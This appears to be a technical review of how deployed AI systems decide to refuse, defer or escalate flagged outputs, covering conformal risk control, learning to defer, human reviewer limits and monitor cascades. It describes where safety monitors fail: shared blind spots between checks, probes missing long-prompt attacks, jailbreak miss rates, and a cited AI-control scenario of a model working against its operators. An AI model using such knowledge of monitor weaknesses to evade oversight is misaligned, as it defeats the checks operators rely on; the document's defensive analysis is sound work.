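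Teaching a model to recognise its limits can also damage its abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve or delegate it. After fine-tuning on the decisions alone, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning on the same decisions preserved essentially all of their performance.

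A system can also refuse before the model has finished answering. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) apply Chow's comparison at every token, or piece of a word, and stop when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of refusing. They prove that if these values are exact, this rule never does worse than always finishing. It can do worse than waiting longer, because an answer that starts badly sometimes recovers.

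In practice, Davidov and colleagues estimate the value with a small probe on the model's activations. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the system used the probe to refuse 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other refusal methods. This is a large gain, but more than a third of the few answers it gave were still wrong.

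### Promising an error rate

Instead of weighing harms, an operator may want to promise customers or a regulator that bad outputs will stay below a certain rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for turning such a promise into a threshold. The operator labels n past outputs as good or bad and runs the monitor on all of them. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of bad outputs that would have passed. The operator then picks the most lenient threshold for which

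(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the promised rate. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next output as if it were certain to be a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the next request will then lead to a delivered bad output with probability at most α. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the monitor. A poor monitor leads to more refusals, and the promise still holds.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the running example were the labelled sample. The original threshold lets 10 bad outputs through, so the operator could promise 0.11%. To promise 0.10%, the operator would need a slightly stricter threshold that lets through at most 9. With fewer than 999 labelled outputs, the operator couldn't promise 0.10% at any threshold, even if nothing bad got through, and the system would have to refuse everything. A promise of one in a million would take 999,999 labelled outputs,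 so the method is poorly suited to rare disasters.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled samples that the operator might have drawn. In a test on medical images with a promised error rate of 10%, the error rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. An operator who calibrates once gets only one such split, and its error rate could be above the promised one.

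The guarantee limits bad outputs as a share of all requests, including refused ones. If a system answers 5% of requests and gets 2% of those answers wrong, it delivers a bad output on 0.1% of requests, but a user who receives an answer has a 2% chance of getting a bad one. The original method can't control the error rate among answered requests, because tightening the threshold can raise that rate by removing good answers and leaving the bad ones.

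Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to the rate among answered requests, at the price of a margin. The rate can exceed α by up to

2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / ((n + 1)·coverage),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves along the ranked outputs when the operator removes one labelled output. (The paper's own statement omits the division by coverage, which its proof requires but which matters little unless the system refuses most requests.) K is small when the monitor ranks outputs well. If it averaged 5 in a sample of 10,000, the margin would be about 0.1 percentage points. That is negligible for a promise of 5% and doubles a promise of 0.1%.

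### When the requests change

These guarantees assume that the labelled outputs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Real traffic changes over time, which can break this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the resulting increase in the rate of bad outputs using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the simplest case, where one distribution replaces another, the rate can rise by at most that distance. If 5% of new requests were of a kind absent from the labelled sample, a guaranteed maximum of 0.1% could become 5.1%.

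The operator can cause such a change without noticing. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B to keep its error rate below 10% on the ARC-Challenge questions it answered. When they switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate with the same threshold was 20.3%. Recalibrating on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the original prompt more formally made hardly any difference, so it would be hard to predict which edits matter.

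Users can also break the assumption, because someone who receives a refusal may reword the request and try again. The requests that follow refusals then differ from those the operator labelled. If the operator knows how the frequency of each kind of request has changed, weighting the labelled examples to match restores the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover the worst case over a set of alterations to each request, if the operator can specify the set beforehand. Neither remedy helps much when people respond to the threshold in ways the operator did not anticipate.

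A guarantee on the average error rate can also hide a group of requests with far more errors than the rest. Salem and colleagues calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% limit in 47% of 500 trials, but never did so with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which by construction made the problem worse. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

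The full method calibrates thresholds for the whole population and for each group, and requires them all to hold at once with 95% confidence. It divides the allowed 5% chance of failure among the groups and uses a group's own threshold first. On ARC-Challenge, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the limit in any trial.

### The good answers lost

The group guarantees were expensive. The following table converts the average results for Qwen3-4B into approximate numbers per 1,000 questions.

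| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 874 | 126 | 0 |
| One threshold | 790 | 59 | 84 |
| Thresholds for every group | 469 | 9 | 405 |

Of the refused answers, 56% were right with one threshold and 78% were right with thresholds for every group. Moving from answering everything to one threshold loses about 1.3 right answers for each wrong one removed, and moving from one threshold to group thresholds loses 6.3. By Chow's rule, the group thresholds are worth using only if a wrong answer does more than 6.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, or if the operator values fairness between groups for its own sake. Many of the refusals were also unnecessary for meeting the stated limit, since the error rate among answered questions fell to 1.8% when 10% was allowed.

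TheR number of good answers lost to refusals depends heavily on the quality of the score. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, about 41% of the answers withheld by a simple log-probability score would have been right, against 15% for semantic entropy at the same coverage. Both figures come from question sets on which the models often fail. Where bad outputs are rare, most refusals will withhold good ones whatever the score. Anthropic's final classifier system, for example, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 were truly dangerous, at least 49 of every 50 flags would be false alarms. Refusing would still be worthwhile if a dangerous answer did more than 49 times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good, which seems a safe assumption for weapons.

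False refusals are also more common on some topics than others. Anthropic's earlier system, for example, raised many false alarms on graduate-level chemistry questions. Agents are another problem, because a single refusal can end a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of one another, and the system stops at the first flag, it will cut short 64% of faultless 50-step tasks. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a chatbot can therefore be too high for an agent.

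### Refusing under attack

A calibrated threshold offers no protection when someone chooses requests in order to produce a miss. The most encouraging theorem for that situation comes from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. A learner receives n labelled examples of ordinary inputs and trains a classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier, the data and the algorithm then supplies n test inputs of any kind. The learner sees these inputs without labels and decides which to refuse. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate on the attacker's inputs and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs can both be kept to about

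√(d/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With a d of 100, a rate of 1% would take about a million examples.

Their algorithm searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with the original one on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Since the labelled data can't show which of the two is right, the algorithm refuses the inputs on which they differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. It has to see the test inputs as a group because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it thousands of times, and the copies look normal individually but are noticeable together.

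This requirement suits a company that reviews a day's traffic overnight better than one that must answer a waiting user. The theorem also assumes that some available classifier labels everything correctly and that the correct labels don't change. If the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below about 10%, the square root of 1%, up to a constant factor. The theorem limits refusals only for inputs that resemble the ordinary ones, so honest users with a new kind of request may get nothing but refusals.

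Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing that an input has been tampered with is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly anyway. The result applies to attackers who can alter an input only within some distance ε, for any measure of distance. If a detector accepts and correctly labels an original input, and either refuses or correctly labels every version of it within ε, then there is a classifier that never refuses and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

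In the proof, when the detector refuses an altered input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of that input for one the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is one such input. Whatever it finds lies within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but it needs no additional training data, and researchers don't know how to build robust classifiers even with unlimited computing time. Tramèr used the result to check whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible. Twelve had reported results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known, and later attacks broke many of those detectors completely.

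The theorem means that a claim to refuse nearly all tampered inputs deserves as much suspicion as a claim to classify them all correctly. It doesn't rule out detection, and it is consistent with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose learner can use a whole batch of test inputs. The theorem is harder to apply to language, because two requests with the same meaning can be worded very differently and two with opposite meanings can differ by one word.

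Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no external filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to pose but take a set amount of computing to solve. Many deployed monitors use much less computing than the model they guard, so they meet the theorem's condition on speed.

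A second theorem in the paper applies to filters that read outputs, even those that use more computation than the model. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's. The theorem covers only harm that is hard to recognise from the output, because obvious harm is easy to filter.

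Both theorems show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct are contrived. They still conclude that safety can't come from filters without access to a model's internals. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out activation probes, which have that access.

Lowering the threshold does not help with outputs of this kind, because the monitor gives good and bad ones the same scores. Stricter refusal removes the same fraction of each, so the risk–coverage curve is flat. Chow's rule then depends only on the base rate of bad outputs and the harms and benefits at stake. Unless someone with better information can judge the individual case, an operator facing a base rate of 1% should refuse the whole category of requests if a bad output does more than 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, and otherwise answer them all.

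## When is it better to hand over to another model or a person?

Refusal leaves the user with nothing, even when a trusted model or a person could have handled the request. Whether deferral is better depends on both how likely the model's output is to be bad and how well the recipient would do on that particular case. A monitor that estimates only the first doesn't provide enough information to decide.

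### Comparing the model with the expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this "learning to defer". Later papers use "expert" for whoever receives the case, whether a person or another model. One example in the 2017 paper is a model that looks for melanoma and can hand cases over to a doctor. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its own uncertainty would send all of these to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain verdict. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over even some cases it is fairly confident about.

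The loss for a single case is

(1 − s)·(model's loss) + s·(expert's loss + γ),

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the cost of asking. If the expert's loss were the same on every case, deferring would always cost the same fixed amount. The problem would then be the one behind Chow's rule, in which every refusal has the same price. Madras and colleagues used this argument to prove that learning when to refuse is a special case of learning when to defer.

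The best rule compares expected losses case by case. The system should defer when

expert's expected loss + γ < model's expected loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a model should hand over a case when the expert is more likely to be right, in the simplest version of the problem, where all errors count equally and asking carries no penalty. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then hand the case to an expert with a 65% chance, but not to one with a 55% chance.

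A monitored system can also refuse, so it has three options to compare. As before, let p be the probability that the output is bad, B the benefit of a good answer and H the harm of a bad one. Let q be the chance that the expert supplies a good answer, e the chance that the expert supplies or approves a bad one, and c the cost of asking. The average values are then

(1 − p)·B − p·H for delivering the output,

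0 for refusing, and

q·B − e·H − c for deferring.

The chances q and e need not add up to 1, because the expert may also return nothing. A high p rules out delivery, but the choice between deferral and refusal depends entirely on the expert.

### The 288 flagged cases

In the running example, the monitor flags 288 of 10,000 outputs, of which 198 are good and 90 are bad. Suppose a trusted model solves 70% of tasks, that this rate also holds for the flagged tasks, and that its failures are harmless. Handing it all 288 cases produces about 202 useful answers, while refusing produces none. About 63 of these answers go to users whose original output was bad, and 139 to users whose original output was good. Another 59 users whose original output was good get a failed attempt instead.

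A human reviewer usually only reads the flagged output and either releases or blocks it. Suppose the reviewer releases every good output and misses 5% of the bad ones. All 198 good outputs then reach their users, along with 4 or 5 of the 90 bad ones. The other 85 or so users get nothing unless the reviewer also has time to do their tasks.

| What happens to the flagged cases | Useful answers | Bad outputs delivered |
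|---|---|---|
| The system delivers them anyway | 198 | 90 |
| The system refuses | 0 | 0 |
| A trusted model answers instead | 202 | 0 |
| A person releases or blocks them | 198 | 4 or 5 |

The monitor's 10 misses are in addition to the figures in every row, so human review raises the total number of bad outputs from 10 under refusal to 14 or 15. If the reviewer's time counted for nothing, review would be worthwhile as long as the harm from a bad output was less than 44 times the benefit of a good one. If each review took time worth half the benefit of a good answer, the limit would fall to 12 times. For requests about weapons, where the ratio of harm to benefit is surely much higher, the operator should refuse rather than let a reviewer with this miss rate release outputs.

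The zero in the trusted model's row is an assumption. If the trusted model gave bad answers to 1% of requests, as the main model does, it would add about 3 bad outputs.

Resampling would recover more answers than this trusted model if the main model's failures were spread evenly. If they were clustered on certain prompts, resampling would recover almost the same number as the trusted model but let through 8 more bad outputs. Deferring to a weaker model therefore makes the most sense for requests on which the main model fails repeatedly.

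### Learning when to defer

To apply the rule, a system has to estimate how well the expert would do on a case before handing it over. Researchers train a function, often called a router or rejector, on past cases where they know both the right answer and the expert's decision.

Researchers can't train the router directly on the deferral loss, because that loss counts mistakes. A tiny change in the router's weights usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weights. Researchers therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss that responds to every small change. However, the rule that minimises the surrogate may not be the best deferral rule. A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions that training can choose from, also gives the best deferral rule.

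Mozannar and Sontag constructed the first consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of labels. They treat "defer" as one more label that a classifier can choose. The loss for each case is

−log P(right label) − [expert was right]·log P(defer),

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every case pushes up the probability of the right label, and the cases that the expert got right also push up the probability of deferring. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, the likeliest label is correct 60% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6/1.8, or 33%, and deferral a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Deferral has the highest probability, so the system hands the image over, as the best rule requires.

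Consistency made a practical difference in Mozannar and Sontag's tests. They also tried an inconsistent loss, based on earlier work by Madras and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training never favoured the expert.

A simpler method trains the classifier in the usual way, trains another model to predict when the expert will be right, and defers to whichever is more likely to be correct. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this also leads to the best rule. A limited model, however, wastes capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag created artificial data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert classified as well as anyone could. Over 200 trials, training the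 classifier and the rejector together was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the simpler method. On CIFAR-10 with only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler method 62.3%. The two methods did about equally well at detecting hate speech in a larger set of tweets. Joint training seems to help mainly when data or model capacity is scarce.

### Several experts

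An operator may have several places to send a case, such as two other models and a human team. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give each expert j its own cost,

c_j = α_j·[expert j is wrong] + β_j,

where α_j is the weight on an error and β_j is a fee for asking. Their surrogate has a separate "defer" label for each expert, and a case pushes up the probability of an expert more strongly the lower that expert's cost is.

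They also prove a stronger guarantee than consistency. Consistency only describes what happens when the surrogate loss is at its exact minimum, but real training stops short of that. Their result limits how far the deferral loss can then be from the best achievable. For one standard surrogate, if training ends with the surrogate loss 0.0001 above its minimum and the available models include the best possible one, the deferral loss is within 2.8 percentage points of the best with one expert and within 5.7 with three.

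The guarantee gets weaker as the number of experts grows, but accuracy can still improve. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, tested a small image classifier that could defer to other models. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.3% with one expert, 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. When deferring to larger models was penalized more, going from two experts to three added only 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

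Minimising early consistent surrogates could also fail to find a combination of classifier and router that made no mistakes, even when one was available. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that certain surrogates avoid this failure and are also consistent, which settled an open question. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the result to several experts.

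This last step raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of four image datasets, but it had a much larger effect on how often the system deferred. On photographs of house numbers, the new loss sent 73% of images to an expert, while two earlier losses sent 21% and 35% with almost the same accuracy. Consulting the expert was free in these tests, so an operator who pays reviewers has to include their fee in the loss. Otherwise, the system may send them most of its work to improve accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point.

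### Leaving the model as it is

Single-stage deferral trains the model and the router together, while two-stage deferral trains only a router for an existing model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for preferring the two-stage version with large language models. Retraining the model along with a router can be far too expensive, and outside users may have access only to the finished model.

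Two-stage training is also preferable when the model is monitored. Single-stage training changes the model's weights, so the developer would lose deferral's main safety advantage over training against the monitor. Two-stage training leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the monitor's error rates stay valid. The router can use the monitor's score as one of its inputs.

In the two-stage version, the existing model is simply one of the experts, and the loss is the cost of whichever expert the router picks. For two experts, one of the surrogates that Mao and colleagues analyse is

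c₁·log(1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)) + c₂·log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the router's scores for the two experts. For cases of a given kind, this is lowest on average when e^(r₁ − r₂) equals the average c₂ divided by the average c₁. If delivering the model's output costs 0.3 on average and handing over costs 0.1, the score for handing over ends up higher, and the router defers.

Routers can also learn to send too many cases to one expert. Cortes and colleagues point out that when one expert is the best choice for most cases, existing algorithms tend to underuse the specialists and do little better than sending everything to that expert. Their method sets a separate margin for each expert, which is how far the router's score for that expert should exceed the others during training. When they tested it on exam questions for language models, the router used small models more where these were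 good enough and used an expensive general model less.

In a monitored system, the router would tend to favour the main model. A router that always delivered the main model's output would make the right choice for 99% of outputs in the running example. An operator can reduce this bias by training the router only on flagged cases, of which 31% are bad, and by counting the full harm of a bad output instead of treating all errors alike.

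### The limits of human reviewers

Human reviewers have limited time. At five minutes per case, one person would need 24 hours to review the 288 flags from 10,000 requests. At the same flag rate, a service with a million requests a day would need about 300 people working eight-hour shifts.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study how a queue of waiting cases should affect the decision. In their model, the cost of asking includes the extra delay that a new case causes for others. If the experts finish at most one case per round, with probability μ, and each waiting case costs w per round, then clearing a queue of b cases costs

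w·b(b + 1)/(2μ)

on average. With w = 1 and μ = 0.5, the first case in a queue adds 2 units of cost and the eleventh adds 22. If a wrong answer costs 100 units, an eleventh case is worth adding only if the model's answer has more than about a 22% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for the first. These figures leave out the reviewer's fee and any cases that arrive later, both of which raise the bar further. A fixed threshold for human review is therefore too strict when reviewers are idle and too lenient when they are busy.

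Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends that answer to an expert. If it becomes overconfident about some kind of answer early on, it stops sending such answers and never gets the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. An operator who has people review only flagged outputs faces a similar problem, because nobody learns about the monitor's misses. Also reviewing a small random sample of unflagged outputs would show how common those misses are.

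Their analysis optimistically assumes that experts are always right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a reviewer in the running example cleared good outputs at those rates, 164 of the 198 would reach users in the early morning and 142 in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, even though they had passed the project's attention checks.

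One solution gives the router a record of the expert's recent successes and failures, so that it can send fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. In three tasks, this router outperformed one that ignored changes over time, though the experts were simulated. The method requires someone to check at least some of the expert's decisions soon afterwards.

Even an alert reviewer will do worse on the cases that a good router selects, because these are harder than average. Mozannar and Sontag don't report this drop directly, but it can be calculated from their results. On a set of images labelled by many people, an average person was right 95.2% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's system left about half of the images to the classifier, which got 99.2% of them right, and the combined accuracy was 96.3%. People must therefore have been right on about 93% of the images they received. The simpler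 method, which compares two confidence estimates, passed only a fifth of the images to people, and the same calculation gives about 91%. People's error rate on those images was 8.8%, almost double their 4.8% on the full set, and the combined system with this method was no more accurate than people working alone.

An operator who measures a reviewer's miss rate on ordinary cases will therefore probably underestimate the rate on flagged ones. If the rate in the running example rose in the same proportion, from 5% to about 9%, the reviewer would release about 8 of the 90 bad outputs instead of 4 or 5.

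Reviewers may also trust the model too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took part after completing 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the physicians exposed to the flawed advice did significantly worse.

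The trial is small and doesn't reproduce a reviewer's situation, since a reviewer knows that a monitor has flagged the output and so has reason to be suspicious. But more than two thirds of the flags in the running example are false alarms, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully. Learning-to-defer systems usually assume that the expert decides independently of the model, which isn't true of a reviewer who starts by reading the model's answer. The operator could ask reviewers to form their own view before they see the answer, though this would take more of their time.

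### What makes a model trusted

A good track record is the most direct reason to trust a model. If people have checked a large sample of its answers to similar requests, the operator can estimate q, its chance of a good answer, and e, its chance of a bad one. Like a calibrated threshold, these estimates may fail when the requests change.

An operator can also trust a model because of what it can't do. A small model that doesn't know how to make a nerve agent can't explain how to make one. A model that can't work out a complicated plan without writing it down will find it harder to hide one from a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Such limits keep e low for certain kinds of harm, but they don't show that q is high, because a model that is quite safe to ask can still be wrong most of the time.

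The model's training history also matters, because a model that nobody has trained against the monitor, directly or indirectly, has had less opportunity to learn what the monitor misses. If the monitor doesn't flag that model's outputs, this is better evidence that they are good.

Sometimes the expert has information that the model lacks, a possibility allowed for by both Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag. A reviewer might be able to see a customer's earlier requests, or run the code instead of only reading it. This could help with outputs whose harm nobody can recognise from the text alone, for which a stricter threshold is useless.

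Whatever the trust is based on, the trusted model should not make the same mistakes as the main one. The language-model judges described earlier often missed the same errors, and two models from the same company, trained on much the same data, may well do the same. The operator should measure the trusted model's accuracy on cases that the main model got wrong, because its average accuracy could be misleading.

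A trusted model can improve the system even if it is less accurate overall than the main model. Madras and colleagues simulated an expert who used extra information to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They then reversed 30% of the expert's predictions about younger defendants, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. A system that had learned to defer sent the expert more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and its best versions were more accurate than either the expert or the model alone. A system that ignored the expert's strengths was less accurate at the same rate of deferral.

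A system that divides decisions between a model and a person can also be more biased than either alone, so testing them separately can miss the problem. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly labelling harmless tweets as hateful or offensive was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was only 0.03 for the simulated expert, but it was 0.449 for the whole system when the simpler method decided which of them should judge each tweet.

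### Agents and hard tasks

Research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its operators, treats deferral to a trusted model or a person as one response to a suspect action. For agents, handing over a single step can save a long task that a refusal would have ended. In the earlier example of faultless 50-step tasks, only 36% finish if the system refuses at the first flag. If a trusted model takes over each flagged step and succeeds 70% of the time, 74% of the tasks finish, and if it succeeds 95% of the time, 95% finish. However, the trusted model starts from whatever the agent did before the flag. If a harmful plan began ten steps earlier, the trusted model might complete it without recognizing it.

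Handing over to a weaker model lowers answer quality most on the hardest tasks. If a quarter of all tasks are hard, the trusted model's 70% average could come from solving 90% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. A false alarm would then give the user a 10% chance of losing a good answer on a routine task and a 90% chance on a hard one.

Hard tasks may also be more common among flagged cases than among requests in general. One of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, raised far more false alarms on graduate-level questions than on a broader exam. If half of the 288 flagged cases were hard, the trusted model would recover 144 answers instead of 202. The users who lost out would mostly be those who needed the stronger model. An operator with a few expert reviewers should therefore generally save them for the hard cases and let the trusted model handle the routine ones, provided the reviewers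 are good enough at hard cases to justify the wait.

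## How are these steps combined in one system, and what do they cost?

Sending hard cases to expert reviewers and routine ones to a trusted model is a small cascade, and large operators build longer ones. A check that uses little compute, often a probe, scores every output, and a more careful check, usually a language model, reviews only the outputs the first check flags. If the second check also flags the output, the system generates a new one, switches to another model, asks a person or refuses. Each stage receives far fewer cases than the one before it, so the operator can spend much more on each case.

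### Two checks in a row

Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ and passes on a share g₁ of all requests. The careful check costs c₂ and passes on a share g₂ of what it receives, and the last step costs c₃. The average cost per request is then

c₁ + g₁·c₂ + g₁·g₂·c₃.

Suppose the careful check is the monitor from the running example, which misses 10% of bad outputs and flags 2% of good ones. The operator first runs a cheap check that misses only 2% of bad outputs but flags 10% of good ones. It flags 1,088 of the 10,000 outputs, and the careful check runs only on those. If the cheap check costs 0.001 cents per output and the careful one 0.2 cents, the two together cost an average of 0.023 cents per output, about a ninth of the cost of running the careful check on everything.

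The last step is a five-minute human review at $2.50, and how often the system needs it depends on how the two checks' errors overlap. A bad output gets through if either check misses it, while a good output goes to the reviewer only if both checks wrongly flag it. With m₁ and m₂ for the miss rates,

combined miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − (share of bad outputs that both miss),

combined false-alarm rate = share of good outputs that both flag.

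If the errors are independent, both checks miss a share m₁·m₂ of bad outputs and flag a share f₁·f₂ of good ones. If the false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the share of good outputs that both flag rises to

f₁·f₂ + ρ·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂)),

and the same formula with m in place of f gives the shared misses.

| Arrangement | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs flagged | Cases for a person | Cost per request |
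|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check on everything | 10 | 198 | 288 | 7.4 cents |
| Cascade, independent errors | 12 | 20 | 108 | 2.7 cents |
| Cascade, correlation of 0.2 | 11 | 103 | 192 | 4.8 cents |
| Cascade, errors overlap fully | 10 | 198 | 288 | 7.2 cents |

Almost all of the money goes to the reviewer. The operator spends about 4.5 cents less per request when errors are independent than when they are fully shared, and this saving is far larger than the cost of the checks. In general, an extra check saves money if it costs less than the next step's cost multiplied by the share of cases the check settles.

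The combined miss rate cannot be lower than that of either check, because outputs that the first, low-compute check lets through are not checked again. The first check therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, even if this produces many false alarms.

An operator who cares more about misses can block an output when either check flags it. If the checks' errors were independent, fewer than one of the 100 bad outputs would get through, but the system would block 1,168 good ones. More bad outputs would get through if the checks tended to miss the same ones, and some published figures suggest how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of harmful cases its monitors caught in a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, they caught 87.7% from the user's prompt, 89.7% from the model's answer and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%,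 79.8% and 80.6%.

If "overall" counts cases caught in either the prompt or the answer, the two checks would have caught about 98.7% of biology cases and 94.9% of cybersecurity cases had their errors been independent. But about half of the biology cases that the monitors missed in the answer were also missed in the prompt, as were nearly all of the cybersecurity cases. Checking the prompt as well as the answer therefore raised the share of cybersecurity cases caught by less than one percentage point.

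### When a confidence threshold is enough

Cascades are older than language models. Kramár and colleagues cite 2001 work by Viola and Jones that used quick tests to discard most of an image, then slower ones to search the rest for an object. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou applied the idea to language models in FrugalGPT, which sent queries to cheaper models first and moved on to a more expensive one if a scoring model rated the answer unreliable.

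*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) examines the simplest rule for passing a case to the next model. The system tries its models in order and stops at the first one that is confident enough, where confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. This rule requires no retraining, and researchers have often found that it does as well as more complicated methods.

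The deferral rule helps explain when a confidence threshold works and when it fails. Under that rule, the system should send case x to the expensive model when that model's chance of being right, q(x), exceeds the cheap model's, p(x), by more than the cost of asking, c. If the expensive model is right about 95% of the time on every kind of case and c is 5 percentage points, the system should send it every case where p(x) is below 90%. A confidence threshold does this if the cheap model's confidence is a good estimate of p(x).

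The threshold fails when q(x) varies in ways that the cheap model's confidence doesn't reflect. If the expensive model specializes in code, sending it medical questions that the cheap model is unsure about wastes money. Some cases are also so ambiguous that both models are right only half the time. The threshold sends these to the expensive model because the cheap model has low confidence in them, but doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

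A monitor can also be confident and wrong, which is its most serious problem. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of the cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. A missed request that scores low enough never reaches the careful check. A better probe design cut the miss rate on long prompts to 3%.

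### Probes backed by language models

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. On their weighted error measure, the probe alone scored 2.6% and Flash alone 2.0%. The cascade had a lower error than either while calling Flash on about 8% of prompts. It had a lower error than Flash alone even when run at around a fiftieth of the cost, which by the cost formula means calling Flash on roughly 2% of prompts.

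The two monitors made different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that developed over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, presumably because Flash's verdicts began to replace the probe's in cases where the probe was more accurate. Replacing Flash with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every cost level. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

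Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, and enforcement against accounts.

Anthropic's classifiers show how the cost formula works out in a real system. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The successor by Cunningham and colleagues went through several designs:

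| Design | Computation, relative to the older design | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
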